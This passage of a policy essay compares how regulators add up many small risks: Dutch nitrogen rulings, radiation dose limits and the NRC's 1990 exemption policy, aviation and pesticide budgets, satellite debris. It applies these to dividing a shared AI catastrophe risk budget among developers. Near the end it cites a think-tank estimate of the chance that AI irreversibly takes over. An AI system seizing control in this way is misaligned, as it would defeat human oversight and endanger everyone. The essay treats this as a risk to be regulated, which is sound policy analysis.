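A mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams. Average deposition in the Netherlands was well over 1,000 moles per hectare, so a farm that added one mole per hectare contributed less than a thousandth of it. The scheme's designers had also avoided the mistake in Wealden by setting the individual thresholds as part of an assessment of all the contributions together.

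The European Court of Justice accepted this design in principle in November 2018 (C-293/17). A state may assess many small sources together and then exempt them individually, but only if the overall assessment leaves no reasonable scientific doubt that the sites will be safe. The state may not rely on future benefits that are still uncertain. In May 2019 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, found that the programme had allowed pollution on the basis of later cuts and nature restoration that might not work. Because the assessment was invalid, the exemptions based on it were invalid too. Thousands of projects stalled, and farmers who had correctly filed a notification were left without valid permission.

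Afterwards the official calculations included contributions as small as 0.005 moles, or 0.07 grams, per hectare. In 2025 the government proposed a new lower bound of 1 mole, two hundred times higher. This time it argued that the computer model can't reliably trace smaller amounts to a particular source. That may well be true, but the contributions of a thousand farms still add up to a measurable load on the heath, even if nobody can trace them individually.

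### What counts as one AI undertaking

No court has had to decide where one AI project ends and another begins. The environmental tests work fairly well for this question, though they were not written for software.

The smallest part is a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saves during training. Developers save checkpoints whenever they like, so checkpoints are like the one-foot sections of pipe. If a rule required assessing the change from each checkpoint to the next, assessors would find almost nothing every time.

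A training run has a clearer beginning and end, but it is usually not much use by itself. After the first and largest run, developers train the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and use software. The first run makes commercial sense only because of these later stages, just as the Idaho road made sense only because of the logging. A developer also could not easily claim that the later stages are too uncertain to assess if they were certain enough to justify the cost of the run. So the tests support treating all of a model's training, and the release it is meant for, as one undertaking.

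Tools added after a model's release are a harder case. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January, lets it run code in March, gives it access to users' email in May, and in July allows it to direct a thousand copies of itself. An assessment of email access alone might find only a privacy problem, while any larger danger would come from a system that can do all these things at once. The tools are useless without the model, but the model sold well without them. If the developer planned the tools in January, the Idaho ruling suggests assessing them then. If it didn't, the January assessment could excusably leave them out, but the pipeline ruling suggests that the July assessment should cover the model with everything added so far.

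A model family, meaning successive versions and sizes built by similar methods, is at the other extreme. Each version usually has its own customers, and a developer can stop at any point in the series, so a family is more like a road network than a pipeline. Treating every version as part of one undertaking would also leave that undertaking with no obvious limit, because each generation builds on the one before. It seems better to assess versions separately and use cumulative assessment to add up the risk from those in use at the same time. A group of models that work only in combination, such as one that plans and another that carries out the plans, might be an exception.

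Timing deserves less weight for AI than for pipelines. A ten-year gap between two pipelines is some evidence that each was worth building without the other. AI developers release models months apart, so nearly all releases would count as simultaneous. A gap is also weak evidence if an old model is still running and a new tool makes it more dangerous.

Existing AI rules do some of this. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a general-purpose model's life cycle begins with its large initial training run, and anything the same provider does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model, so the provider can't treat each checkpoint as a separate model. California's Senate Bill 53 also counts the computing power used for later training towards the threshold that brings a model under the law. But it requires a new public report only for a new model or a "substantially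 modified" one, and a developer might make a long series of changes without considering any of them substantial.

A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy addressed this by requiring a full assessment once the company had accumulated six months' worth of improvements since the last one, however small each was. The company now reports regularly on all its public models together, which has a similar effect. Both approaches follow a schedule, so nobody has to argue about which changes belong together.

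The European guidelines are weaker where several companies modify one model. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Four companies could each add 30 per cent in turn, for a total of 120 per cent, and none would cross that threshold relative to the original model. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, and most such modifications are probably harmless. But small contributions can add up, as they did in the Irish bogs, where most peat cutters were also harmless individually.

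### Delay, scope and causal links

The objections that persuaded the American justices apply to AI too. Delay may be the most serious. WHYY's *House passes bill to speed up energy, infrastructure permits* puts the typical NEPA review at five years or more, longer than most AI models stay in use. If a developer makes a change every week, even a three-month review before each one would be unworkable. Some changes are also repairs, and delaying them prolongs the danger. A sensible rule would let developers make urgent safety fixes at once and count them in the next periodic assessment. The Dutch experience suggests another reason to assess the combined effect early. The authorities granted permissions for four years before the courts found the total unsound, and the delay that followed was far worse than a slower start would have been.

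An assessment that covered every use of a model by every customer would never end. Environmental assessors limit their scope to a particular place, such as one forest or heath. AI risks aren't confined to a place, but an assessor can limit the scope to a particular outcome instead. To estimate the combined risk that AI will help somebody build a biological weapon, an assessor only has to consider the models that give useful help with biology. That is still a large task, but a much smaller one than assessing everything AI might do.

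Causal links vary more. When a stranger combines a freely downloadable model with his own software, the developer can fairly say it had no part in the second step, but it can't say this about tools it added itself. Products that customers build on the developer's service, and that the developer could cut off, fall in between. The justices' emphasis on authority helps here, because a company that controls a later step has no good reason to leave it out of the assessment.

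Cumulative assessment would fail if each developer or agency looked only at what it controls. By the reasoning in the railway case, an agency that permits data centres could ignore the models that companies train in them. A regulator with authority over every frontier developer could not ignore any of their releases on those grounds. It could also ask each company what it plans to release next. A cumulative assessment needs that information, and competitors can't ask each other for it.

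## Limits on the total and limits on each source

Radiation regulators have spent decades dealing with small doses that each look harmless. One person may receive a little radiation from a power station, a hospital's waste and a smoke detector, each run or sold by somebody different. Regulators therefore set a limit on the total, a lower cap on each source, and a much lower level below which they leave a source alone.

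### The sievert and the straight line

The system needs a common unit for adding doses from different sources. To get a dose in sieverts, a physicist takes the energy that each organ absorbs per kilogram, adjusts it for how damaging that kind of radiation is and how vulnerable the organ is, and adds up the results. A sievert is a large dose, so regulators mostly work in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. A return flight across the United States gives a passenger about 0.05 mSv, and natural radiation gives someone in Washington, DC, roughly 3 mSv a year, two-thirds of it from radon gas.

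Regulators then assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, and that no dose is so small that it carries no risk. This is the linear no-threshold model, or LNT. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used a risk of 5 per cent per sievert in a policy statement printed in the Federal Register (1990), which gives these figures for fatal cancer:

| Extra dose per year | Risk from one year's dose | Risk from 70 years at that dose |
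|---|---|---|
| 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 290 |
| 0.1 mSv | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.01 mSv | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 29,000 |
| 0.001 mSv | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 290,000 |

If the risk from radiation is proportional to the dose, an extra millisievert adds the same risk whatever dose the person has already received. A regulator can therefore judge one source without knowing about the others, and the total risk is the sum of the risks from each source.

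A threshold would spoil this. Suppose radiation did no harm below 5 mSv a year. A source that adds 1 mSv would be harmless to somebody who otherwise receives 3 mSv, but not to somebody who already receives 4.9. Each source might look safer, but nobody could call it safe without adding up the rest. (The eight chemicals in the yeast experiment had much the same effect, since each did nothing detectable until the others were there too.)

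### Four layers of protection

Most countries base their rules on recommendations from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of specialists. The current ones are in Publication 103, by the ICRP (2007). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turns such recommendations into safety standards for governments. Together they give a member of the public four layers of protection:

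| Layer | Level | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | 1 mSv a year | All regulated sources together |
| Constraint | Commonly 0.3 mSv a year or less | One source |
| Optimisation | As low as reasonably achievable | Each source, below its constraint |
| Exemption | About 0.01 mSv a year | One source or practice too small to regulate |

The limit excludes natural radiation and the patient's own medical treatment. According to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*, a regulator may allow more than 1 mSv in a single year in special circumstances, if the average over five years stays within 1 mSv a year.

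A constraint is a cap that designers work under when they plan a source. Until 1990 the ICRP applied its dose limit to each source separately. Once the limit applied to the total dose, each source needed its own cap, or the first plant in a district could have used up the whole allowance. But constraints don't limit the number of sources. Three sources at 0.3 mSv each give the same neighbour 0.9 mSv, and a fourth takes him over the limit.

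This seldom happens, partly because few people live close to several large sources and partly because operators have to reduce doses further wherever they can at reasonable cost, which keeps a typical source well below its constraint. This requirement is called optimisation, and American regulators call it ALARA, for "as low as is reasonably achievable".

Exemption levels for radiation allow for several sources at once, unlike the de minimis lines that philosophers have proposed. The IAEA's 1988 guidance treated a yearly dose of a few tens of microsieverts as trivial for one person. Because the same person might be exposed to several exempt practices, it set the level for each at about 10 microsieverts (0.01 millisieverts). Nobody made a similar allowance when setting the 1 in 10,000 line in the toy case.

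The exemption level did not allow for a hundred exempt sources each giving the same person the full 0.01 mSv in a year. Together they would give that person 1 mSv, the whole public limit, without a regulator having looked at any of them again. The usual answer is that so many sources are unlikely to each give one person the full dose in the same year. That depends on where people live and what they buy, so somebody has to keep checking it.

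### Adding doses over many people

All the numbers so far are meant to protect each person individually. Suppose one factory gives 0.01 mSv a year to each of 100 neighbours, while another gives the same dose to each of 100 million customers. The risk to each person is equally trivial in both cases. But if risk rises in a straight line with dose, the first factory would cause a death about once in 20,000 years and the second about 50 deaths a year.

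Regulators introduced collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, to show the difference. It is 0.001 person-sieverts for the first factory and 1,000 for the second. A cap on collective dose stops a source from qualifying for exemption merely because each person's dose is small.

The ICRP nevertheless advises against using collective dose to predict deaths from trivial doses over huge populations. If everyone alive received one extra microsievert, the collective dose would be about 8,000 person-sieverts. Multiplying that by a risk that scientists have extrapolated from far higher doses would give 400 deaths, but nobody has observed extra cancers at anything like one microsievert. According to the NRC, about a fifth of Americans can expect to die of solid cancers anyway, so no survey could find the extra ones. A single total also doesn't show who receives the radiation or when, which matters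 if most of it will fall on people born centuries from now.

This is good advice about forecasts, and collective dose is still useful for comparing ways to run the same plant. But the advice doesn't show that the harm is zero. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, quoted in the Federal Register, warned that the true risk at very low doses could be above or below the straight line. The advice is a better reason for screening, described earlier, where a regulator spends its effort elsewhere, than for treating the risk as zero.

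The advice is also about adding up the doses that many people receive from one source. With the hundred exempt sources, the sum is of the doses that one person receives from many sources, and the warning gives no reason not to add those.

### Below Regulatory Concern

In the United States, an attempt to set general exemption levels lasted about two years. In 1985 Congress had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find a way of exempting the least radioactive waste. On 3 July 1990 the NRC published a broader policy, called "Below Regulatory Concern", that covered waste, consumer products, recycled equipment and the release of formerly contaminated land. The NRC argued that people don't avoid Denver even though the radiation dose there is 0.6 to 0.7 mSv a year higher than in Washington, so they evidently accept differences of 0.05 to 0.1 mSv without thinking about them.

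Under the policy, an exempt practice could give people in the most exposed group an average dose of up to 0.1 mSv a year. For widespread practices, such as consumer products, the interim level was 0.01 mSv a year. If a practice also stayed below 10 person-sieverts a year in collective dose, the NRC saw no point in analysing or reducing the total further. The NRC could exempt even practices with larger doses case by case.

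To guard against splitting, the NRC promised to define practices broadly, so that it would judge an exemption's effect "in its entirety and not in a piecemeal fashion". But its chairman, Kenneth Carr, acknowledged that it had not settled whether the collective criterion would apply to the clean-up of old nuclear sites as a whole or to each site. With fifty sites, the criterion would allow a total of 10 person-sieverts a year if it applied to the clean-up as a whole, and 500 if it applied to each site.

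NRC Commissioner James Curtiss supported the policy in general but objected to the collective criterion of 10 person-sieverts a year. By the NRC's own estimate of risk, that dose means half a death a year. Curtiss thought it reasonable to expect about fifteen exemptions at or near that level, which together would cause between five and ten cancers or other health effects annually. He wanted a criterion of 1 person-sievert, which the IAEA had recommended. He also pointed out that the effluents of all operating American reactors combined had given the public a collective dose of only about 1.1 person-sieverts in 1986.

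Carr answered that the criterion ensured less than one health effect per practice. He also cited a United Nations committee, which had said that a collective dose of a few person-sieverts would most likely cause no deaths. This is true of a single practice. If a practice is expected to cause half a death a year, the chance that it causes none in a given year is about 61 per cent. But the chance that fifteen such practices cause no deaths that year is about 1 in 1,800, so Carr's answer is misleading about their combined effect.

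Carr's better argument was that the public already lived with collective doses of this size. Watches with luminous dials accounted for 12 person-sieverts a year, smoke detectors for 8, and gas mantles for camping lanterns for 86. By the NRC's coefficient, together they would cause about five deaths a year, which is the bottom of the range that Curtiss called unacceptable. Few buyers can have known this, so their acceptance doesn't prove much. The products also differ in their benefits, since smoke detectors save lives and luminous watches are only convenient. The NRC had declined to consider whether a practice was worth its risk because it thought society should judge that, not a regulator, and Curtiss objected to this as well.

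The two men also disagreed about doses to one person. Carr accepted that a handful of practices at 0.1 mSv each could bring somebody close to 1 mSv. He thought this highly improbable, because the NRC would monitor how far the exposed groups overlapped and their total dose. But he also said the NRC didn't know how many exemptions people would request or how many it would grant, which was why the stricter level for consumer products was only interim. Curtiss wanted to make it permanent. Some of the staff had doubted the looser level earlier. According to an NRC list of documents, its office for nuclear materials refused to back 0.1 mSv in September 1988 and accepted 0.01 mSv.

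The NRC meant the collective dose to catch small doses to many people, but a further rule, which drew less attention, put a de minimis cutoff inside that sum. Applicants could leave out anyone who received less than 0.001 mSv a year. A product that gave just under that to every one of the 250 million Americans of 1990 would have had a real collective dose of nearly 250 person-sieverts, with about twelve expected deaths a year, but an official collective dose of zero.

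The strongest opposition to the policy concerned waste. The NRC wanted its exemptions to bind the states, which would have prevented a state from requiring that exempt waste go to a licensed site. Curtiss found it odd to call a risk too small for federal concern and then dictate how a state should handle it. By September 1990 the House was considering two bills to let states regulate such waste (NRC, 1990). Congress ended the dispute with the *Energy Policy Act of 1992*, which revoked the 1990 policy and a narrower one from 1986, and confirmed that states could regulate the disposal of waste that the NRC exempts in future.

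Existing exemptions, including the one for smoke detectors, survived. The common standard for them disappeared, along with the NRC's plan to review them all against it. Congress may have been right to distrust the numbers, but returning to separate decisions didn't make anyone responsible for the total.

### The dispute over small doses

The linear no-threshold (LNT) model is now in dispute. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer rises roughly in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, the effect is too small to distinguish from the ordinary cancer rate. Critics point out that cells repair damaged DNA, and some believe that low doses are good for people. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the model because no authoritative scientific body endorsed the alternative as a basis for regulation.

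On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said that LNT lacked a "sound scientific basis". It also asked the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be needed.

The NRC released its proposal at the start of July 2026 and published it formally on 15 July. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as potentially the most significant revision of these standards since 1991. The NRC did not follow the order's position on the science. It found no agreed alternative to the linear model and no evidence to support a fixed threshold for cancer. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv.

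The proposal would instead remove ALARA from the regulations. The NRC complains that "reasonable" has lost its meaning, so operators keep reducing doses that are already tiny, and many spend far more on this than the NRC's own benchmark. Operators would instead have to take specific precautions as doses pass set levels. The NRC estimates that the change would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is modest given the claim that these rules are holding back nuclear power.

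The public limit would stay at 1 mSv, though operators could apply for a higher one case by case. The NRC would also revise but keep a separate constraint on what a plant releases into the environment. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, "We're just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) objected that the NRC had confirmed the science behind LNT while greatly weakening the protections built on it.

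The NRC's position is consistent, because accepting LNT doesn't require reducing every dose at any cost. But the change matters for the total, because optimisation accounts for much of the gap between what sources may emit and what they do emit. In 1990 Carr noted that reactor operators had reduced their collective dose to about a ninth of the level that the NRC's design objectives roughly implied. If every source's emissions rose towards its cap, the total could rise a great deal without anyone breaking a rule. The NRC replies that its limits are far below the levels associated with health effects, and that it expects industry practice and the remaining standards to keep doses down.

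The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees. The NRC took comments on its own proposal until 31 August, and AIP reported that final rules were due in November. A rule on licensing hearings under the same order became final on 3 November, but the radiation rule still appears to be pending. In October, the NRC also proposed a rule that would change the amounts of radioactive material people may own without a licence. The new amounts come from a table drawn up to decide which containers need labels, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026).

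### What would carry over to AI

AI regulation has no unit like the sievert. At exempt levels, radiation regulators can't measure harm directly, and even measuring the dose is usually impractical. Instead, they measure a material's radioactivity before it leaves the licensee's control, model how people will come into contact with it, and convert the estimated dose into a risk. Tests of an AI model's dangerous capabilities are a little like the measurement of radioactivity, but regulators can't convert a test score into a chance of catastrophe because AI has no equivalent of the bomb survivors' medical records.

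If that chance were known, the radiation rules would catch what the rule in the toy case misses. Suppose the catastrophe kills everyone. A release with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing it then imposes the same risk of death on each person as 0.2 mSv:

| Toy case, per year | Risk of death for each person | Equivalent dose |
|---|---|---|
| One release | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 mSv |
| One developer (4 releases) | 1 in 25,000 | 0.8 mSv |
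| Five developers (20 releases) | 1 in 5,000 | 4 mSv |

Under a constraint of 0.3 mSv, a single release would pass, but a developer's total for the year would not, and the five developers together would exceed the public limit fourfold. This result depends on adding up releases over a year and treating the developer as the source. If a developer could register each release as a separate source, it would satisfy every constraint.

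Radiation doses add more reliably than AI risks do. The dose from one nuclear plant doesn't change the harm caused by the dose from another, but AI models may share a flaw or be dangerous only in combination. A regulator could therefore treat the sum as a cautious upper estimate only if each developer's risk figure included what its model might do in combination with other developers' models.

Enforcing a limit on the total also requires someone who can see all the sources. The NRC licenses and inspects every commercial reactor in the United States, and Carr was confident about multiple exemptions because the agency could watch for overlaps. National regulators can mostly do this alone for radiation, because people receive most of their dose from nearby sources. An engineered pandemic would cross borders, so a regulator that counted only its own country's developers could keep its total under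 the limit while the risk to its citizens was several times higher. No existing body inspects frontier developers in every country.

Radiation regulators also benefit from the distance between sources. They identify the people likely to receive the highest dose, such as a family that lives beside a plant and drinks from a nearby well, and add up only the sources that reach them. A hundred exempt sources in a hundred different towns would not bring anyone to the 1 mSv limit. In a global AI catastrophe, everyone is exposed to every model. Regulators would not have to search for the most exposed group, but they would also lose the main reason why the radiation exemption level can be as high as a hundredth of the limit. An exemption for AI would have to allow for all the releases in the world.

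The largest difference is whether the deaths are spread out or happen all at once. If 10 million people each receive 1 mSv a year, the straight line implies about 500 deaths annually, with little variation from year to year. A government can compare that with the benefits, compensate people, and tighten the rules if later evidence shows that the risk is higher than estimated. If the same 10 million people instead face a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of all dying together, the risk to each person and the average number of deaths are the same. But in nearly every year nobody dies, which provides very little evidence about whether the estimate was right. It makes sense to let a power station exceed 1 mSv in one year and make up for it over the next four, or to set an interim limit and revise it with experience, as Carr proposed. A regulator facing a single catastrophe would need to include the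 safety margin before the first release, because it might not be able to correct the limit afterwards.

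## Dividing a shared risk budget

A risk budget is a fixed total of tolerated risk, divided among contributors or periods. Suppose governments agree to tolerate at most a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over the next fifty years. Spread evenly, that allows a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. If five developers share it equally, each is allowed 1 in 25,000 a year, and a developer that makes four releases a year is allowed 1 in 100,000 per release.

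These are the numbers of the toy case in reverse order. There, 1 in 100,000 was simply how dangerous each release happened to be. Here it is an allowance, and the regulator has to recalculate it whenever the circumstances change:

| Situation | Allowance per release | Total over fifty years if every allowance stays at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, four releases a year each | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
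| The same five, twelve releases a year each | 1 in 300,000 | 3% |
| Twenty developers, four releases a year each | 1 in 400,000 | 3.9% |
| Five developers whose releases all share one possible flaw | 1 in 100 | 0.001% |

If the number of developers grows from five to twenty, the original five each lose three-quarters of their allowance without doing anything differently. This gives them a reason to keep newcomers out. A regulator that expects newcomers might hold back part of the budget from the start.

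The last row uses the earlier example of a single shared flaw, where the world runs the risk only once. A regulator will rarely know how much of the risk is shared by all developers. It could set aside half the budget for a flaw in the training method they all use, which would leave each release 1 in 200,000 for its own dangers. It would have to count the shared flaw once rather than add up five developers' estimates of it. If it can't separate the shared risk from the risks specific to each release, the cautious choice is to treat the releases as independent.

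Suppose one of the five developers makes releases that each carry a 1 in 25,000 chance of catastrophe, four times its allowance. To stay within the budget, the other four would have to cut their risk to 1 in 400,000 per release. If they keep using their full allowances instead, the total risk rises to 1.6 per cent. A single release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe uses up five years of all five developers' combined allowance.

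A developer that exceeds its share of the risk budget can't reliably make up for it later, the way a power station can after a year above its dose limit, because the catastrophe may already have happened.

The budget has to limit each year's risk as well as the total, and risk already taken has to count towards the total even if no catastrophe followed. After ten safe years, people might want to start again with the full 1 per cent, because the 0.2 per cent already used no longer threatens anyone. But if developers used the whole 1 per cent every year and received a new budget after each year the world survived, the cumulative risk over fifty years would be about 39 per cent.

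### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, which writers on AI often quote, is one share of a larger budget. Certification guidance for large aircraft explains how regulators derived it. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited catastrophes from all system failures combined to one in ten million flight-hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share of one in a billion.

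People sometimes omit the factor of a hundred when they borrow the one-in-a-billion figure. For example, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents and converts it to one in 114,155 plane-years. The budget for all system failures combined is a hundred times larger, about one in 1,140 plane-years of continuous flying, and accidents from other causes, such as pilot error, add to that.

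The regulators described the figure of a hundred as arbitrary, and an aircraft with 300 such conditions could exceed the overall budget even if each condition met its limit. The method still worked because engineers could test components and investigators could compare the forecasts with real accidents. But it limits accidents per flight hour, so the expected total rises with traffic. At one accident per ten million hours, a world fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have an average of five such accidents annually, or ten if it flew twice as much. In the 1990s, Boeing projected that without a lower accident rate, growing traffic would mean an airliner crash almost every week by 2015. An American commission responded in 1997 by setting a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

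### The pesticide risk cup

Before 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mostly judged each use of a pesticide separately. The Food Quality Protection Act of that year required it to limit people's total exposure. The EPA had to add up a person's exposure to a chemical from food, drinking water and use around the home, and to consider the combined effects of chemicals that cause harm in the same way.

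EPA officials explained this with the image of a cup. To find its size, they typically take the highest dose that had no harmful effect in animals and divide it by 100, to allow for differences between species and between people. To protect children, the Act requires them to divide by another ten, unless reliable data support a different factor. Each approved use adds some exposure to the cup. When it is full, the agency can't approve another use until the manufacturer removes or reduces an existing one.

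For chemicals with the same effect, the agency adjusts each dose for potency and adds the results, much as the researchers did with the eight chemicals in the yeast experiment. One manufacturer's product can therefore use up part of the shared risk budget and leave less for another's.

A legal limit on total risk doesn't determine which uses should be allowed within it. In 2000, the makers of the insecticide chlorpyrifos agreed with the EPA to end nearly all household uses and to stop its use on tomatoes, while most other farm uses continued. In 2021, the agency revoked permission for any residue of it on food. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2023 because the agency's own staff had identified eleven crops on which farmers could perhaps keep using it safely, and the agency hadn't properly considered allowing only those. The staff had chosen the eleven partly because using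 the insecticide on them had a high benefit to growers.

The cup also measures exposure, and the agency treats exposure below the limit as safe with reasonable certainty. An AI risk budget would instead permit a known chance of catastrophe.

### Satellites that each pass

When a satellite falls out of orbit, pieces of it may reach the ground. Under American guidelines, the expected number of casualties from a re-entry should be below 1 in 10,000. That limit is strict if re-entries are rare. But suppose a company runs 10,000 satellites and replaces each after five years. Two thousand re-enter every year, and if each is just under the limit, the company should expect to injure or kill somebody about once every five years.

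In a 2023 report to Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that by 2035 about 28,000 dangerous fragments of satellites would reach the ground each year, injuring or killing an average of 0.6 people a year. The estimate assumed that the planned constellations would grow as expected and that debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites would survive re-entry. Starlink accounted for most of those expected casualties.

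SpaceX called the estimate preposterous. It said that its satellites burn up completely, that the FAA's contractor had relied on an old NASA study of a different company's satellites, and that 325 Starlink satellites had already come down without anyone finding debris. That last point is weak evidence, since most debris would fall into the sea or on empty land. SpaceX later acknowledged that a 2.5-kilogram piece of a Starlink satellite had landed on a farm in Canada in 2024. Still, the company was right that the result depends on how much of each satellite survives, and an error in that amount too small to matter for a single satellite is multiplied by thousands.

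### Who gets the allowance

If a regulator with authority over every AI developer set the 1 per cent budget, it could divide the budget in at least six ways. The methods differ in how they affect newcomers and developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

| Rule | Who gains | What it rewards | Newcomers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Small developers | Being a separate company | Get a share, at everyone else's expense | Get the same share but may use it up faster |
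| Past use | Established developers, especially risky ones | Having taken risks before the count | Start with nothing | Do well only if their developer has a long record |
| Expected public benefit | Makers of, say, medical or defensive tools | A convincing case for the product | Can win with a better idea | Do well if free access counts as a benefit |
| Lowest cost of reduction | Developers that would find cuts expensive | Being hard to make safe | May face large cuts, since they can still change their designs | Keep more if limits on access count as a cost |
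| Auction or trade | Rich developers, and the public if it gets the revenue | Expected profit | Need money but no record | Struggle unless a donor pays |
| First come | The fastest developers | Speed | Find nothing left | Do well only if they come early |

If every company got an equal share of the risk budget, a company could split in two and claim two shares. The regulator would then need a rule against segmentation for companies as well as for projects. Equal shares also ignore size, so a laboratory with one harmless model would get as much as a company that serves a billion people.

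Governments often divide allowances by past use because established companies would otherwise block the scheme. Under the American sulphur programme of 1990, power plants received most of their pollution permits free, largely according to the fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. The government held back a small share for auction so that newcomers could buy permits. The same rule for AI would give the largest allowance to whichever developer had been least careful. A developer that expects such a rule also has a reason to take more risk before the regulator starts counting it.

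Dividing the budget by public benefit is the method most closely tied to whether a risk is worth taking, but it gives officials enormous discretion. They have to compare the value of a possible cancer drug with that of a better programming assistant, and each developer will exaggerate the benefits of its own product. In 1990, American nuclear regulators declined to make such judgements about consumer products.

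Suppose one developer can lower its yearly risk by 1 in 100,000 for $1 million, while another would have to spend $20 million to achieve the same. If the total has to fall by that amount, it makes sense for the first developer to make the cut. But the regulator doesn't know either cost, and both companies would claim that safety is expensive. Trade can solve this, because the second developer could pay the first $5 million to make the cut, and both would be better off. As long as bargaining is easy, the cheapest cuts happen whoever holds the permits at the start, though the starting division still determines who profits.

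First come, first served seems the worst rule for dividing an AI risk budget. If the regulator offered the whole fifty-year budget at once, developers could use it up in the first few years. They would also hurry, which makes releases more dangerous.

Open-weight models raise a further problem under every rule because nobody can recall them. A model with a risk of 1 in a million a year uses 2 in a million of the budget if its developer runs it on its own computers and retires it after two years. If the developer instead releases the weights and people use the model for ten years at the same yearly risk, it uses 10 in a million, the whole allowance for one release. The regulator would have to count all of that against the budget on the day of release. To be fair, the amount would also have to include the chance that other people later remove the model's safeguards. Some open-weight models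 may lower risk elsewhere, for instance by helping outside researchers find flaws, so the regulator should count the net effect.

### Buying permission to endanger people

Trading these allowances would let a company buy the right to risk other people's lives, which many people find wrong in itself. When governments were negotiating tradable limits on greenhouse gases in 1997, the philosopher Michael Sandel objected that such trade turns a fine into a fee, which carries none of a fine's disapproval. A company that has paid a fee may feel no further obligation.

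The American sulphur dioxide permits, however, are a precedent for trading risk. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that kill people, so the permits in effect allowed power companies to impose a risk of death, and the government let the companies trade them. Defenders of trading can say that the cap protects the public and trade only changes who uses the permits. Without trade, the cap would be the same, but keeping within it would cost more.

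Trade in a local pollutant such as sulphur can also move the danger from one group of people to another, for example from the countryside to a city. This matters less for a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere, because each person faces the same total risk whichever developer creates it. In that respect, trade in catastrophic risk is easier to defend.

When one developer sells its risk allowance to another, the people endangered have no part in the trade and receive none of the money. Auctioning allowances and giving the revenue to the public would partly address this, but only for people in the country that holds the auction. Paying people also isn't the same as getting their consent, and nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction afterwards.

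Trade also makes false measurements more harmful. A developer might overstate its current risk, receive a large allowance, claim a reduction that never happened and sell the unused allowance. The buyer would then take on more risk without any actual reduction to offset it.

Trading risk permits therefore seems defensible only within a total risk that people have accepted for other reasons, and only if holding a permit doesn't replace the duty to take cheap precautions. A developer that could halve its risk for a few thousand dollars still owes it to everyone else to do so, even if it has bought permits for all of that risk. For now, the difficulty of measuring risk is probably enough to rule out trade.

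### Risk thresholds for AI

Nobody has introduced a budget like this for AI, but several proposals contain parts of one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that companies say how much risk would be too much. For example, a threshold might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause a certain amount of damage not rise by more than some number of percentage points. A company would then model how the damage could happen, find the capability at which the risk would pass the threshold, and use that capability as its practical limit. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds similarly to decide which safety measures are adequate.

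Stating the acceptable risk beforehand should make it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is fine. But this kind of limit restricts only the risk that one system adds. Five companies could each add the permitted amount, and each could do so again with its next system. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, and a regulator could at least look at all the companies together.

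Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk from AI systems that society is willing to accept, which sounds like a sector-wide budget. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10 per cent per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They want regulators to set the figure democratically and, until then, each developer to set and publish its own. If five developers each adopted the 10 per cent limit for their own models, the chance that at least one of them enabled such damage could be 41 per cent a year.

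They also explain how to apply a tolerance in daily work. A developer chooses a measure of danger, such as a score on hacking tasks, and a measure of protection, such as how often containment succeeds. As the danger rises, the protection has to rise too to keep the risk within the tolerance. If the protection falls short, development stops until it improves.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides a single system's allowed risk among its datasets, hardware and models, and describes software that watches the system's behaviour and estimates how much each part contributes. Each part has to stay within its own share, so a system can fail this requirement even if its total risk is acceptable. Banerjee and Raju treat the division as a diagnostic tool because the parts can interact, and their guarantees for the true risk depend on the estimates being well calibrated. Like a radiation constraint,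 such a budget doesn't limit the number of systems.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the think tank AI Futures Project, starts with a total risk and divides it among companies and months. It supposes, as an example, that developing AI at full speed, from systems that fully automate coding to systems better than the top human experts at almost everything, would bring a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It also supposes that with a good system of limits, the United States could lower this to about 40 per cent and still stay ahead of China. For three companies, the 40 per cent comes to an average of roughly 1 per cent per company per month. At that rate, they would together reach 40 per cent in about seventeen months.

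This limit applies to each company, but it comes from a total for the sector, so a fourth company would require a lower limit. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the figure is enormous by aviation's standards. The 40 per cent is an illustrative guess at the best that one country could achieve alone. Nobody has judged it acceptable, and people who think 1 per cent is already too much would reject it.

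### The call for common limits

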